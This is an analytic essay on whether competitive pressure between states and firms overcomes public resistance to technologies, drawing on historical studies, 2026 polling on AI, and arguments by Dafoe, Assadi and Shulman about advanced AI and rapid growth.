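# Can competition between states and firms overcome public resistance to a powerful technology?

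## What it means for competition to overcome public resistance

Most countries able to build nuclear reactors have argued over them for decades, yet the great powers all built the bomb. A common explanation for such contrasts is competitive pressure. A state or firm faces this pressure when it loses power, income or market share, or fears it will, because rivals adopt a technology and it does not. According to this explanation, strong enough pressure outweighs public resistance, meaning opposition among citizens, workers or consumers.

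How far competition explains the adoption of technologies that the public resists is an old question in the history and politics of technology, and AI has made it more urgent. Some writers argue that a valuable enough technology will arrive whatever the public thinks, because a few well-informed actors will take it up and their rivals will have to follow. Others point to valuable technologies that societies refused or put off for long periods, sometimes without any treaty. A third group doubts that competition is the main cause of adoption and thinks governments largely copy one another. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since people use "refused" and "overcame" to mean several different things.

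### What counts as refusal

A refusal is a decision, by an actor able to develop or use a technology, not to do so or to delay it. This definition excludes a fair number of historical cases in which an actor was only slow to see how a technology could be used. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, recounts how the British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. The British Navy, which was the best in the world at using battleships, was slow to see this other use, but it had not refused it.

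An actor's reason for passing up a technology also matters. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases where an actor might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up over harms that would not fall directly on that actor. A company that shelves a product because it would lose money doesn't qualify. This narrower definition is more useful for testing the power of competition, since there is no competitive pressure to adopt something worthless. But it is awkward to apply, because somebody has to estimate the gain from a technology that the actor never used. It also isn't always clear who the actor is. Harm to citizens, for example, falls on others if the actor is the government, but on the actor itself if the actor is the nation.

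An actor can refuse a technology at four stages: research, where people find out whether something is possible; development, where they build a working version; deployment, where someone first puts it to practical use; and wide use. A government can fund research but forbid deployment, and a company can develop a technology but decline certain customers. According to Horowitz in 2018, the AI company DeepMind rejected work with military organisations. The public usually encounters a technology at deployment or later, after researchers and investors have committed to it.

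What a country gives up by refusing a technology also depends on the stage at which it refuses. Horowitz argues that a new technology's effect on power depends much more on how organisations adopt and use it than on the technology itself. This suggests that a country usually loses more by refusing to use a technology widely than by refusing to be its inventor. How much it loses by delaying depends on how easily latecomers can copy. Horowitz expects military uses of AI to spread quickly if they stay close to commercial products, and to give early adopters a larger lead if they come out of specialised defence research. In the first case, a country loses little by waiting a few years but possibly a lot by never adopting.

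So delay and permanent refusal should be treated separately. A prediction that competition wins "in the end" is compatible with a delay of five years or a hundred, and should include a date. Some opponents mainly want a delay, because it gives time to write safety rules or retrain workers.

Refusal by one state also differs from collective refusal, in which all or nearly all the actors able to adopt a technology hold back, with or without a formal agreement. Which kind of refusal opponents need depends on the harm they fear. People who don't want a data centre next door get what they want if their county rejects it. People who think that advanced AI (AI able to do at least most human intellectual work) could escape human control gain very little if one country abstains while others continue.

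### From opinion to outcome

For public resistance to change what happens to a technology, five things normally have to hold:

1. People object to it.
2. The objection becomes salient: it matters enough to them to affect how they vote, buy or protest.
3. It reaches a law or a company's decision.
4. Someone enforces the law, or the company keeps to its decision.
5. Rivals do not undo the result, for instance by supplying the forbidden product from abroad or by creating pressure for repeal.

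A poll majority against a technology establishes that people object. It leaves the other four open.

American opinion on AI in 2026 shows that many people can object to a technology while few consider it a top issue. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year. Just before the November elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited a poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community. But in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 1% of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3% put it second. The cost of living was the first or second choice of 46%. Politicians act on what they believe voters care about. In a spring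 survey of senior congressional staff, published in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% expected inflation and living costs to be.

Some evidence points the other way. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* described polling by David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This is mostly compatible with the Echelon poll, where abortion got 2% across both choices and the environment 6%, so AI could overtake both and still rank far below the cost of living. How much voters care about an issue can also change quickly, so a poll from June is a poor guide to the following year.

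Salience matters because legislators have limited time. *Who Leads?*, a study of how legislators and the public influence each other's priorities, treats responsiveness as two steps: politicians must first pay attention to the issues their constituents care about, then act in line with what those constituents want. It also cites earlier work in which changes in the problems Americans named as most important closely tracked changes in the share of congressional hearings on them. An objection to a technology has to compete with other issues for that attention. In October 2026, about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted lower living costs to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and roughly 7 in 10 wanted an end to the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

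Turning attention into law is harder. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, health care and education, and compared it with what the states did. Policy responded strongly to opinion but matched the majority's wishes only half the time. Both can be true because greater support can make a law more likely even if a bare majority is not enough to pass it.

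Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared legislators' votes on 33 state laws with their districts' votes on the same laws, which citizens had forced to a referendum. Legislators sided with their district's majority in 66% of 4,192 votes. When their own ideology conflicted with the majority's position, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. Matsusaka thinks 66% is probably an underestimate, because citizens tend to challenge laws on which legislators have failed to represent them.

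It's less clear how much salience helps at this point. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a study of seven health and immigration policies, found that the gap between opinion and policy narrowed somewhat, and that states were more likely to bring policy into line with opinion when the majority was lopsided. Matsusaka found that legislators were no more likely to vote with their district when media attention was high or when they held a competitive seat. Both may be right, since they measured different things, state policy and individual legislators' votes. Matsusaka's explanation is that voters get their way mainly by electing people who already agree with them. If so, a salient objection changes policy less by putting pressure on sitting legislators than by getting them replaced, which takes at least one election. All these figures come from American states, and few of the laws concern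 technology, so they are only a rough guide to a political fight over AI.

There are no comparable statistics on enforcement or the response of rivals, but arithmetic shows how each added condition makes an objection less likely to determine the outcome. Suppose people object, and each of the four later conditions holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have held. The objection then determines the outcome about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If each condition holds only half the time, the figure is about 6%. These numbers are illustrative, and they may understate the public's influence, because companies sometimes drop a product to avoid a fight.

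Competition has overcome public resistance only where rivals' adoption of the technology, or the fear of it, defeated opposition that would otherwise have prevailed. Resistance can also fail for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as when a proposed ban fails because voters care more about grocery prices.

### Four ways competition acts

The most direct way competition can overcome resistance is by eliminating those who resist. Rivals that have adopted the technology conquer the state or bankrupt the firm that refused it, without having to persuade anyone. Firms often go bankrupt but states now seldom disappear, so over a span of years elimination is mainly a threat to firms.

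Fear of elimination acts sooner, because a government or a board that expects to lose by holding out will imitate its rivals while it still can. Neorealism, a school of international relations that explains what states do largely by their need for security, predicts in its simplest version that a state will rapidly copy any rival's better way of generating power. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, test that prediction on government institutions in nineteenth-century Asia, where Meiji Japan modernised its state and Qing China failed to. They argue that a long-dominant state is slower than one with a history of weakness to recognise that its own model is in crisis. Even after it does, the outcome depends on whether leaders are willing to adopt foreign practices and whether the elite stays united. If they're right, a serious foreign threat isn't enough to produce imitation.

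Competition can also draw capital and skilled people away from jurisdictions that refuse a technology and toward a regulatory haven, a jurisdiction that permits what others forbid. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, explain how this works for capital. As long as competing countries regulate about equally, investors have no regulatory reason to prefer one over another, and all of them can keep strict rules. If one government then loosens its rules, for whatever reason, the others have to weigh rules they like against the investment and jobs they might lose. They may give way even if investors are wrong about the advantages of the looser regime.

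The argument assumes that the rule in question affects where investment or exports go, that the effects show up within a few years, and that governments know whom they are competing with. Simmons and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the best-known version, a "race to the bottom" in social spending, and found it "decidedly mixed". They found the research on taxation inconclusive. They don't discuss the movement of skilled people, which could matter more for a technology that depends on a few experts. This mechanism applies mostly to states and regions within them, but a firm that refuses a technology faces similar pressure when its investors and engineers go to a competitor.

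Finally, citizens may see other countries benefiting from the technology and change their minds. The nearest equivalent for a firm is a customer who wants what a rival sells. Simmons and colleagues call the general process learning, and they have policymakers in mind more than voters. People revise their beliefs in response to results abroad, but not necessarily towards the truth. Policymakers may look only at the most conspicuous successes. Learning can also strengthen resistance, for example after a disaster abroad.

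Changes of mind also differ from the other mechanisms because a government that adopts a technology in response to new public support is giving its citizens what they now want. Such cases show that competition can end opposition, but not that it can override opposition that persists.

### The strong and the conditional thesis

The strong form of the thesis is that competition overcomes resistance whatever the public thinks. If a technology is valuable enough, some capable actor will adopt it and the rest will follow, so resistance can affect only the timing and details. The conditional form is that competition overcomes resistance under certain conditions, but resistance can prevail otherwise.

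A single lasting collective refusal of a very valuable technology would refute the strong form. Its defenders could reply that the technology can't have been valuable enough, so the test works only if value is judged by something other than whether people adopted the technology. The conditional form can fit any history if enough conditions are added, so it is worth testing only if its proponents fix the conditions before they look at the cases.

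The strong form is close to technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change more than society directs technology. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) argues that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI, including US senator Bernie Sanders, presents it as at some level out of control. This is a little unfair to Sanders, who also insisted that the harms were not inevitable. But the remedies the article quotes from his October 2025 lecture, including a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy, are ways to live with AI rather than refuse it.

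The article also argues that belief in determinism has consequences whether or not determinism is true. Its example is Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of atomic weapons. The letter helped to start an American race against a German programme that never became a sustained effort. The effect of such beliefs complicates any test of the thesis, because legislators who think refusal is futile won't attempt it, and the adoption that follows will look like confirmation.

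### Where the positions part

Much of the dispute is about how large an advantage the technology gives. A technology that decides wars puts more pressure on a government than one that makes electricity slightly cheaper, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about which of these it resembles. They also disagree about whether domestic opponents can block a technology only in their own town or industry, or can restrain a national government even after rivals have moved ahead.

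The strong thesis also assumes that an actor does better by adopting the technology than by holding back while others adopt it. That may be false if the technology is dangerous enough to harm whoever gets it first, and a government that understood the danger would then have a selfish reason to stop.

The remaining disagreement is over whether states can refuse a technology collectively and check that others are refusing too. A state willing to hold back if its rivals do may still go ahead if it can't tell what they are doing. Optimists about refusal think states can solve that problem often enough to matter, sometimes through shared norms and without a treaty. Pessimists expect at least one capable actor to defect, and think one defector is enough for competition to overcome public resistance.

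## The argument that competition selects technologies over the long run

The most general argument for the strong thesis resembles the theory of natural selection. Societies with more useful technologies gain territory, people and money at the expense of the rest, and their technologies spread with them, whatever any particular society wanted. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe formulated this idea as military–economic adaptationism, the thesis that military and economic competition confines societies to certain technological paths.

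### What Dafoe defends

Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to criticise other people's work. Dafoe thinks the label covers some valuable ideas, and that part of the confusion comes from the word "technology". If it means only machines, it is easy to object that machines do nothing until people organise themselves to use them. Dafoe writes instead about sociotechnical systems, which include the skills and institutions that make the machines work. A state's advantage usually comes from the whole system. Aircraft carriers, for instance, did little for the British Navy while it treated them as platforms for spotter planes.

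Dafoe also separates two kinds of claim that are both called determinism. One is about autonomy, the extent to which technology follows a course that people can't easily redirect. The other is about how strongly technology shapes society once it exists. Both can be held in weaker or stronger forms, and a person can accept one without the other. For example, a historian might think that cars remade American cities without thinking that Americans were bound to adopt cars.

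The argument from competition mainly explains why technology seems to follow its own course. People who try to steer it elsewhere lose ground to rivals who don't.

The main opponents of determinism are constructivists, who explain technologies by the choices and conflicts of social groups. Dafoe argues that both sides can be right under different conditions, and that the most prominent condition is the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one factory over ten years will find people arguing about what to install, and several outcomes will look possible. Someone who compares many countries over several centuries will see most of them end up with similar equipment. So determinism could hold over centuries even if sustained public resistance can keep a technology out for a lifetime.

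Dafoe presents military–economic adaptationism as one case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which can also accommodate constructivist explanations. Roughly, in the broader theory, sociotechnical systems vary and some spread at the expense of others, which might be because of war and trade, consumer taste, or political power. Adaptationists and constructivists therefore disagree partly over an empirical question, which is how much of the selection comes from military and economic competition.

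### The argument in premises

The argument can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt.
2. Some of these technologies make the societies that adopt them more powerful or richer.
3. Powerful and rich societies displace the others, or the others copy them.
4. So, over time, advantageous technologies spread, whatever each society preferred.

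Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a good example, the rise of farming. Farming produces more food from a given piece of land than foraging, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so most people would probably not have chosen this outcome for humanity. Assadi considers this a plausible reading of the evidence but not a settled one.

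Societies differ in the technologies they use. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology* notes that the societies of Mesoamerica and the Andes did not use wheels before 1492. Some of the largest Indigenous empires in the Americas also had no written language. Mesoamerica may have lacked wheels because it had no horses or oxen, but the argument holds whatever causes the variation.

The argument requires some variation between societies. If every society able to adopt a technology refuses it, the argument's first premise fails, because there is no adopter to outcompete the rest. Assadi points out that very different countries have similar rules on human cloning, so near-uniformity is possible, at least where the competitive stakes look modest.

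The second premise is hard to test because people tend to infer a technology's advantage from its later success. Writing, for example, seems essential to a large empire, yet research by Gary Feinman, David Carballo and others, reported by the Field Museum (2022), found that larger societies in pre-Hispanic Mesoamerica did not consistently have more elaborate writing, mathematics and calendars. A technology's advantage also depends on circumstances, since a cart is much less useful when there is nothing to pull it.

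The third premise combines conquest, which needs nobody's consent, with imitation, which a government has to choose. We can't tell from the analogy with evolution which process is at work. The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks Darwinian principles quite likely apply to human society at some level of abstraction, but denies that social scientists must therefore change their practices substantially. Even if some practices outcompete others, we still have to find out why each one spread.

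### Ten thousand years of weapons

In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues tested several explanations of how military technology developed before the Industrial Revolution. They chose 35 regions around the world, each roughly 100 km by 100 km, and identified the polities (independent political units, from villages to empires) that occupied each region at every century mark. This gave them 373 polities over almost 10,000 years. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each polity had, combined these records into a score, and used a regression to predict each region's score from conditions a century earlier.

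A region's previous score was by far the best predictor. World population, the arrival of iron and cavalry, the region's closeness to the Silk Routes, and speaking a language related to that of a well-armed society also mattered. Agricultural productivity had a weaker and less reliable effect. Without the region's previous score and linguistic ties, the other factors still explained 72% of the variation.

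Surprisingly, a polity's own population, territory and administrative sophistication had no detectable effect on its weapons, which seem to have depended much more on the network it belonged to. Arabia's societies were relatively small-scale in the early first millennium CE, but they adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, as trade drew them closer to the Roman and Persian empires.

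Regions also converged on the same equipment. Turchin and colleagues counted the specific technologies each region shared with others. The first regions to share ten or more with another region did so between 3000 and 2500 BCE, and the number of such regions grew over time.

This is roughly what the selection argument predicts, and it is good evidence that local preferences did not keep societies' military technologies different for long once those societies were in contact. It is weaker evidence that competition was the reason, because Turchin and colleagues did not separate regions that copied weapons from regions where a conqueror brought them, and they did not measure the intensity of warfare directly. Places near the Silk Routes had more enemies to worry about, but they also had more opportunities to learn about new weapons.

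Weapons are also the most favourable case for the argument. A society that faces mounted archers has an obvious and urgent use for cavalry or better walls. The benefits of most technologies are less immediate, and opponents have more time to organise.

### Two centuries of railways, telephones and tractors

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied mostly civilian technologies and measured rivalry more directly. They followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. The outcome was the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person, such as kilometres of railway per person.

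Their main explanatory variable was how concentrated power was among states. They used a standard index that averages each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. From those shares they calculated

concentration = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where sᵢ is the share of state i and n is the number of states. The result is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if a single state has everything.

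Milner and Solstad argue that when power is spread more evenly among states, a typical state faces more challenges from rivals of similar strength, and so has more reason to adopt technologies that make it stronger. In their formal model, a government weighs the gain in strength against domestic lobbying. Firms that would lose from a technology oppose it, while consumers who would gain support it. More international competition makes the government value the technology more. It also weakens the firms' opposition, because they too would suffer if their country lost a dispute.

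The data fitted this account. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected rate of adoption rose by about 31%, from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Excluding televisions and cash machines, which are unlikely to help much in a conflict, made the relationship about 20% stronger. This supports the account, since a general economic boom would not obviously produce that difference.

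Milner and Solstad also ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. They acknowledge that this shows the order of the changes, not that one caused the other. To support a causal reading, they cite Sweden, whose parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years until the Crimean War made defence more urgent.

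A country that makes more steel and uses more energy has already adopted technology, so including steel and energy in the index could make the result circular. When Milner and Solstad removed both, the effect became slightly larger. A harder problem is that concentration has only one value each year for the whole world. Their main analysis has more than 80,000 observations but only 188 yearly values of concentration, with few large swings, some of the biggest after major wars. The relationship held when they used just the 188 yearly averages, and when they controlled for the Cold War, the aftermath of the world wars and the pace of invention. It is still difficult to rule out other changes over the same two centuries as the cause.

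The choice of technologies matters more when asking whether societies can refuse one. All 20 were in the sample partly because many countries came to use them widely. Studying successful technologies can show whether competition made them spread faster, but not how often societies rejected something valuable without serious consequences.

The opponents in the model are also mainly established firms, and the public wants the technology. Milner and Solstad note that the model applies to any two groups, as long as one favours the technology and the other opposes it. But foreign threats may affect resistance from most voters differently than resistance from a canal company. The 31% increase in speed is large, but it fits the conditional thesis at least as well as the strong one.

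They also suggest that when a few states hold most of the power, those states may find it easier to cooperate in holding a technology back, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, a more even distribution of power both increases the incentive to adopt a technology and makes joint restraint harder.

### Whether humanity will choose its future

Assadi asks what happens if this process continues for a very long time. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market, and compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied.

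An evolutionary future could come about because certain practices remain advantageous indefinitely, so that anyone who abandoned them would fall behind. It could also come about because competition changes what the main actors want. Assadi's example is a world run by digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The minds most committed to their work might multiply until their goals were far from what their creators intended. Stopping the competition at that point would not restore the original goals.

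Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent this:

- A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
- States could coordinate strongly enough to do the same without a world government.
- Defence could be so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders were in roughly this position before outsiders had ships that could reach them.

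Someone who thinks that competition will settle the future if all three are absent can put a lower bound on the probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't offer an estimate, but argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence. For example, a person could get the bound below 1% by thinking each safeguard nearly 80% likely to appear even if the earlier ones had failed. The calculation excludes human extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI, so anyone who takes those seriously should lower the final figure.

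The argument's weak point is its assumption that competition determines every outcome when the three safeguards are missing. There has never been a world government, and coordination and defence have rarely been strong enough to make up for its absence. Yet Assadi accepts that deliberate choices have shaped history for centuries at a time, through constitutions and religions for example. Assadi also accepts that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels despite an apparent economic cost.

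Assadi replies that the modern period may be unusual. People today are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can keep practices that put them at some disadvantage. If growth eventually stops and population catches up, people may lose that freedom. Technology is also changing so quickly that what works best at one stage may not have time to spread before the next. If progress slowed, it would have that time.

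This second reason implies that selection through the rise and fall of whole societies should be weakest when technology is changing fastest. That makes it harder to use the long-run argument to predict the next ten years of a fast-moving technology. Over a decade, competition between states would have to work mostly through what governments expect to happen to them.

Assadi also thinks that advanced AI could make choices last longer. If AI systems made the most important decisions and their goals did not drift, the people who set those goals could fix a society's values for a very long time. This would count as choosing the future, even if only a small group made the choice.

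### If conquest is rare

Because conquest is now rare, selection among states must work mostly through imitation, although firms still go bankrupt or lose business to regulatory havens. Imitation depends on leaders' preferences. Leaders copy what they believe will help them, and they may be mistaken or unwilling to accept the domestic consequences, as the rulers of Qing China were.

A defender of the argument can answer that threats short of conquest are enough. In Milner and Solstad's account, governments adopt technology to avoid coercion as well as attack, and a state can lose a great deal of bargaining power without losing its independence. This seems right, but it narrows the thesis to a claim about how much governments fear falling behind, and a government that is not very afraid can give its voters what they want.

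### The societies that left no record

The historical record also overrepresents survivors. To know that some societies won because of their technology, historians have to compare them with societies that lost, which often left little behind. *No True Scotland* (Maas 2026) gives the example of wooden towers, at least 400 feet tall, that the Kushan built near modern Peshawar in the second century. Lightning eventually burned them down completely.

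Maas also quotes an account of central Amazonia, where a Spanish expedition in the 1540s saw large wooden cities and fleets with thousands of armed men. A century later the cities and fleets were gone, after Old World diseases had killed as many as 95% of the people in the basin. Their disappearance is very weak evidence of whether the inhabitants' way of building or farming was competitive.

Turchin and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling regions across the world, including Hawaii and New Guinea, instead of starting with famous civilisations. They can't eliminate it, because they still rely on surviving traces, and metal weapons last longer than wooden ones.

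Maas's larger complaint is that people dismiss inconvenient cases. Premodern societies followed widely different technological paths, but a determinist can always say that the exceptions were not true technological civilisations. Maas considers five criteria for such a civilisation and thinks none of them works well: familiar trappings such as monuments and roads, lasting art, how well a society treated its people, its resilience, and its contribution to the Industrial Revolution. The first can be circular, because if a society must have certain technologies to count as a civilisation, then all civilisations had them by definition.

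The appeal to the Industrial Revolution is the most serious of the five. Maas quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought capitalism created an economic "force field" that made the path of technology more predictable than it had been in ancient China or Rome. Maas responds that historians still disagree about whether the decisive factor in the Industrial Revolution was coal, population, printing, a culture of improvement or something else, so nobody can say with confidence which earlier paths were relevant. But Maas grants that recent societies similar to our own are more informative.

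This doesn't fully answer Heilbroner. Competition between firms may have been much stronger after the Industrial Revolution, whatever caused it. If so, premodern variety shows what was possible under weaker competition. Refusals by societies under strong pressure would be better evidence, and some may be among the roughly 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment in a separate survey by Maas.

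The selection argument starts from the premise that societies differ, so variety counts against it only if large differences persist among societies that are in contact and competing. Some of Maas's examples, such as the stick charts that Marshall Islanders used for navigation, come from places far from most potential rivals, where, according to the theory, unusual technologies should last.

Other examples are more damaging to the argument. Maas points to the Sea Peoples, who helped to bring down richer states at the end of the Bronze Age although they lacked those states' technology, and to states whose complex supply chains left them more exposed to ecological shocks. In such cases, what made a society powerful in ordinary times may also have made it fragile. A neighbour that did without the same technology would have seemed backward for generations but outlasted the more powerful society.

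## The argument that a few adopters are enough

Selection among whole societies can take centuries. The independent researcher Carl Shulman thinks advanced AI could have a similar effect within a few years, and that a single willing jurisdiction could start it. He made the case in 2024 in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. (AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means roughly the same as advanced AI.)

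### Why the gain could be so large

Shulman imagines AI that can do any mental work the most productive people can do, running on computers about as energy-efficient as a human brain. It could also control robots well enough to replace manual workers. Today, a country that keeps building factories eventually lacks people to run them, so each extra factory is worth less. AI and robots that did the work would remove that limit. The economy could then grow as fast as its machines could make more machines, until it ran short of natural resources or produced more heat than the Earth could shed.

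He bases his estimates of how fast that would be mostly on payback times. A leading AI chip cost about $30,000 in 2024, and Shulman thinks it did roughly as much computation as a human brain. A professional who charges $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours. An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000 and, with good enough software, could replace several factory workers and pay for itself in under a year. The best solar panels already return the energy it takes to make them within a year. Very rapid expansion would lengthen these times, because new factories would have to earn back their cost much sooner than usual, but Shulman expects better technology to more than make up for this. He estimates that the world economy would double in months, compared with about 15 years now.

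These numbers are better evidence that very fast growth is physically possible than that it will happen. The chip calculation, for instance, values an hour of skilled work at $100, and that price would fall as AI workers became plentiful. But Shulman's argument requires only a gain large enough for one country's success to tempt or alarm the others, not an economy that doubles every month.

### One permissive jurisdiction

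Wiblin objects that people already restrict construction heavily, so it is hard to imagine them allowing hundreds of times more of it. Shulman agrees that rich countries restrict building, at great cost. But China and Dubai have put up whole cities very quickly, and he expects governments to do more to attract investors when the investment is worth more. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has already built up industries other than oil by offering businesses a favourable environment. If the United States were forgoing incomes of a million dollars or more per person by not allowing the necessary construction, and the UAE could multiply its own income a hundredfold by allowing it, Shulman thinks the UAE would do so.

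In Wiblin's summary of the argument, which Shulman confirmed, restrictions elsewhere would then weaken for two reasons. Voters would see how rich the haven was becoming and want the same for themselves. Governments would also fear falling far behind their rivals, and only this second reason involves overriding public resistance.

Shulman thinks the military fear is the stronger of the two. He cites the First Gulf War, where he estimates a casualty ratio of hundreds to one or more in favour of the American-led coalition, largely because it had guided weapons. The coalition's technological lead was only a few decades. An economy that made decades of progress in a year or two could gain a similar lead.

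He also expects AI to help weaken restrictions directly. Cheap AI lawyers would make the paperwork easier, and AI advisers could help politicians and voters adjust.

### Why nuclear power and modified crops may be poor guides

Sceptics often point out that many countries have restricted nuclear power and genetically modified crops despite their benefits. Shulman thinks much of that regulation was a mistake, but that it is weak evidence of how countries will treat advanced AI.

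Nuclear power and an automated economy differ in how much a few adopters can gain by themselves. France gets a large share of its electricity from nuclear reactors, but it can't supply the whole world, and nuclear power was never cheap enough for France to profitably turn it into hydrogen or liquid fuel and ship it everywhere. So when most countries hold back from nuclear power, most of the potential benefit is lost. An automated economy could keep expanding, at first locally, then in the territory of trading partners, and eventually at sea and in space, so a minority of the world could realise the full gain.

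Advanced AI would also bring much larger gains than civilian nuclear power or modified crops. Nuclear power offers somewhat cheaper electricity and cleaner air, which are worth having but don't decide a state's fate, and Shulman says much the same of modified crops. No country would have lost the Cold War because it built too few civilian reactors. But nuclear weapons had no substitute, and the major powers either built them or relied on an ally that had. Shulman expects advanced AI to have some of the military importance of nuclear weapons and far more economic importance than nuclear power.

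All of these differences rest on predictions about AI. If AI raised output by only a few per cent, the economic incentive to adopt it would be much like that for nuclear power. The military difference depends less on explosive growth, because a weapon can decide a war without raising output.

### If the great powers agreed

Wiblin also asked whether people might choose to slow down because they would be much richer, have more to lose, and feel that the world was unstable. Shulman found this plausible up to a point. Even someone who likes growth might prefer an economy that doubles every year to one that doubles every month, to allow time to deal with a new bioweapon or an AI system that had escaped control. He compared holding elections every four or five years at the faster pace to holding a single election for the whole Industrial Revolution. If voters get their way mainly by replacing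 legislators, as Matsusaka's research suggests, they might not have a chance to replace them before the adopters were far ahead.

A concern for safety can also be a reason to speed up, because people who want their own country to be careful may be even more afraid of being careful while a rival races ahead. Shulman therefore thinks a slowdown depends on the great powers agreeing to limits that relieve this fear, in which case "you could see a significant slowdown". Even then, he doubts that they would restrict growth drastically, because voters who knew that a little more growth would cure common fatal diseases would demand the cures.

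Shulman holds a version of the conditional thesis. He is willing to debate whether the chance of a slowdown in advanced AI is 10% or 90%, but he rejects the inference from past restrictions, because they required much less cooperation. One country could ban reactors or modified crops on its own, and other countries went on using them. Holding back advanced AI would take an agreement among all the great powers, and they would have to give up much more.

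He does see room for a deal. When no one knows who would win a race, each bloc would probably dislike being militarily helpless more than it would enjoy having its rivals at its mercy. But the blocs would have to prepare for a deal, and work out how to check compliance, years before everyone could see that extreme power was within reach.

### How long it takes to overtake everyone else

A simple model shows how much depends on the growth rate. Suppose adopters start with 1% of world output and refusers with 99%. Refusers grow by 2% a year, and adopters grow at a higher rate g. The two groups produce the same amount after T years, when

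(1 + g)ᵀ = 99 × 1.02ᵀ

and therefore

T = ln(99) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1.02)]

At 3% growth, adopters need about 471 years. At 30% they need 19, and if they double their output every year they need 7. The same calculation for other starting shares gives these results:

| Adopters' yearly growth | Years to parity from 0.1% of world output | From 1% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 708 | 471 | 225 |
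| 30% | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| 100% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The growth rate matters more than the starting share. Adopters that start with a thousandth of world output and double their output every year match the rest of the world's output long before adopters that start with a tenth and grow at 3% a year.

If adoption instead raises output by 5% only once, and both groups then grow at the same rate, the refusers' output stays about 94 times the adopters'. To catch up in one step, adopters would have to multiply their output by 99, which Shulman's hypothetical hundredfold gain would just achieve.

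Refusers would face pressure well before adopters matched their combined output. After five years of 30% annual growth, adopters would produce 3.7 times as much as at the start, while refusers would produce only 10% more. Voters would notice the difference, even though adopters would still have only about 3% of world output. Adopters would also overtake individual refusers before overtaking all of them combined. They would pass a refuser that began with a quarter of world output after about 13 years if they grew at 30% a year, and after about 5 if they doubled annually.

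The model's least realistic assumption is that refusers never respond. In a more realistic version, they can lift their restrictions at any time and then grow as fast as the adopters. If the adopters' output doubles every year and the refusers wait three years before joining them, the refusers still have 93% of world output and keep that share afterwards. A large bloc can therefore watch a small haven for a while before responding, without losing much of its share.

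A country can't safely wait like this when its rival is the same size. If one country doubles its output every year while the other waits for three years, the first ends up about seven and a half times as large. This suggests that the pressure on a great power would come mainly from another great power, and much less from a haven like the UAE. Faster growth would leave every country less time. If output doubled every month, the three years would shrink to three months.

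The model's other omissions overstate the adopters' advantage in some ways and understate it in others. The model omits any harm the technology does to adopters, and it makes refusers look worse off than if they could buy the adopters' cheap goods. But it measures output, not weapons, so a haven with 7% of world output and far better arms might already be dangerous. Latecomers might also be unable to match the leaders' growth rate. Growth at these rates couldn't continue for long without reaching physical limits, though, and adopters might not be able to start it at all without equipment from the refusers.

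### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in April 2025 that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between the invention of better AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each has its own speed limits, so faster invention need not change the economy much faster.

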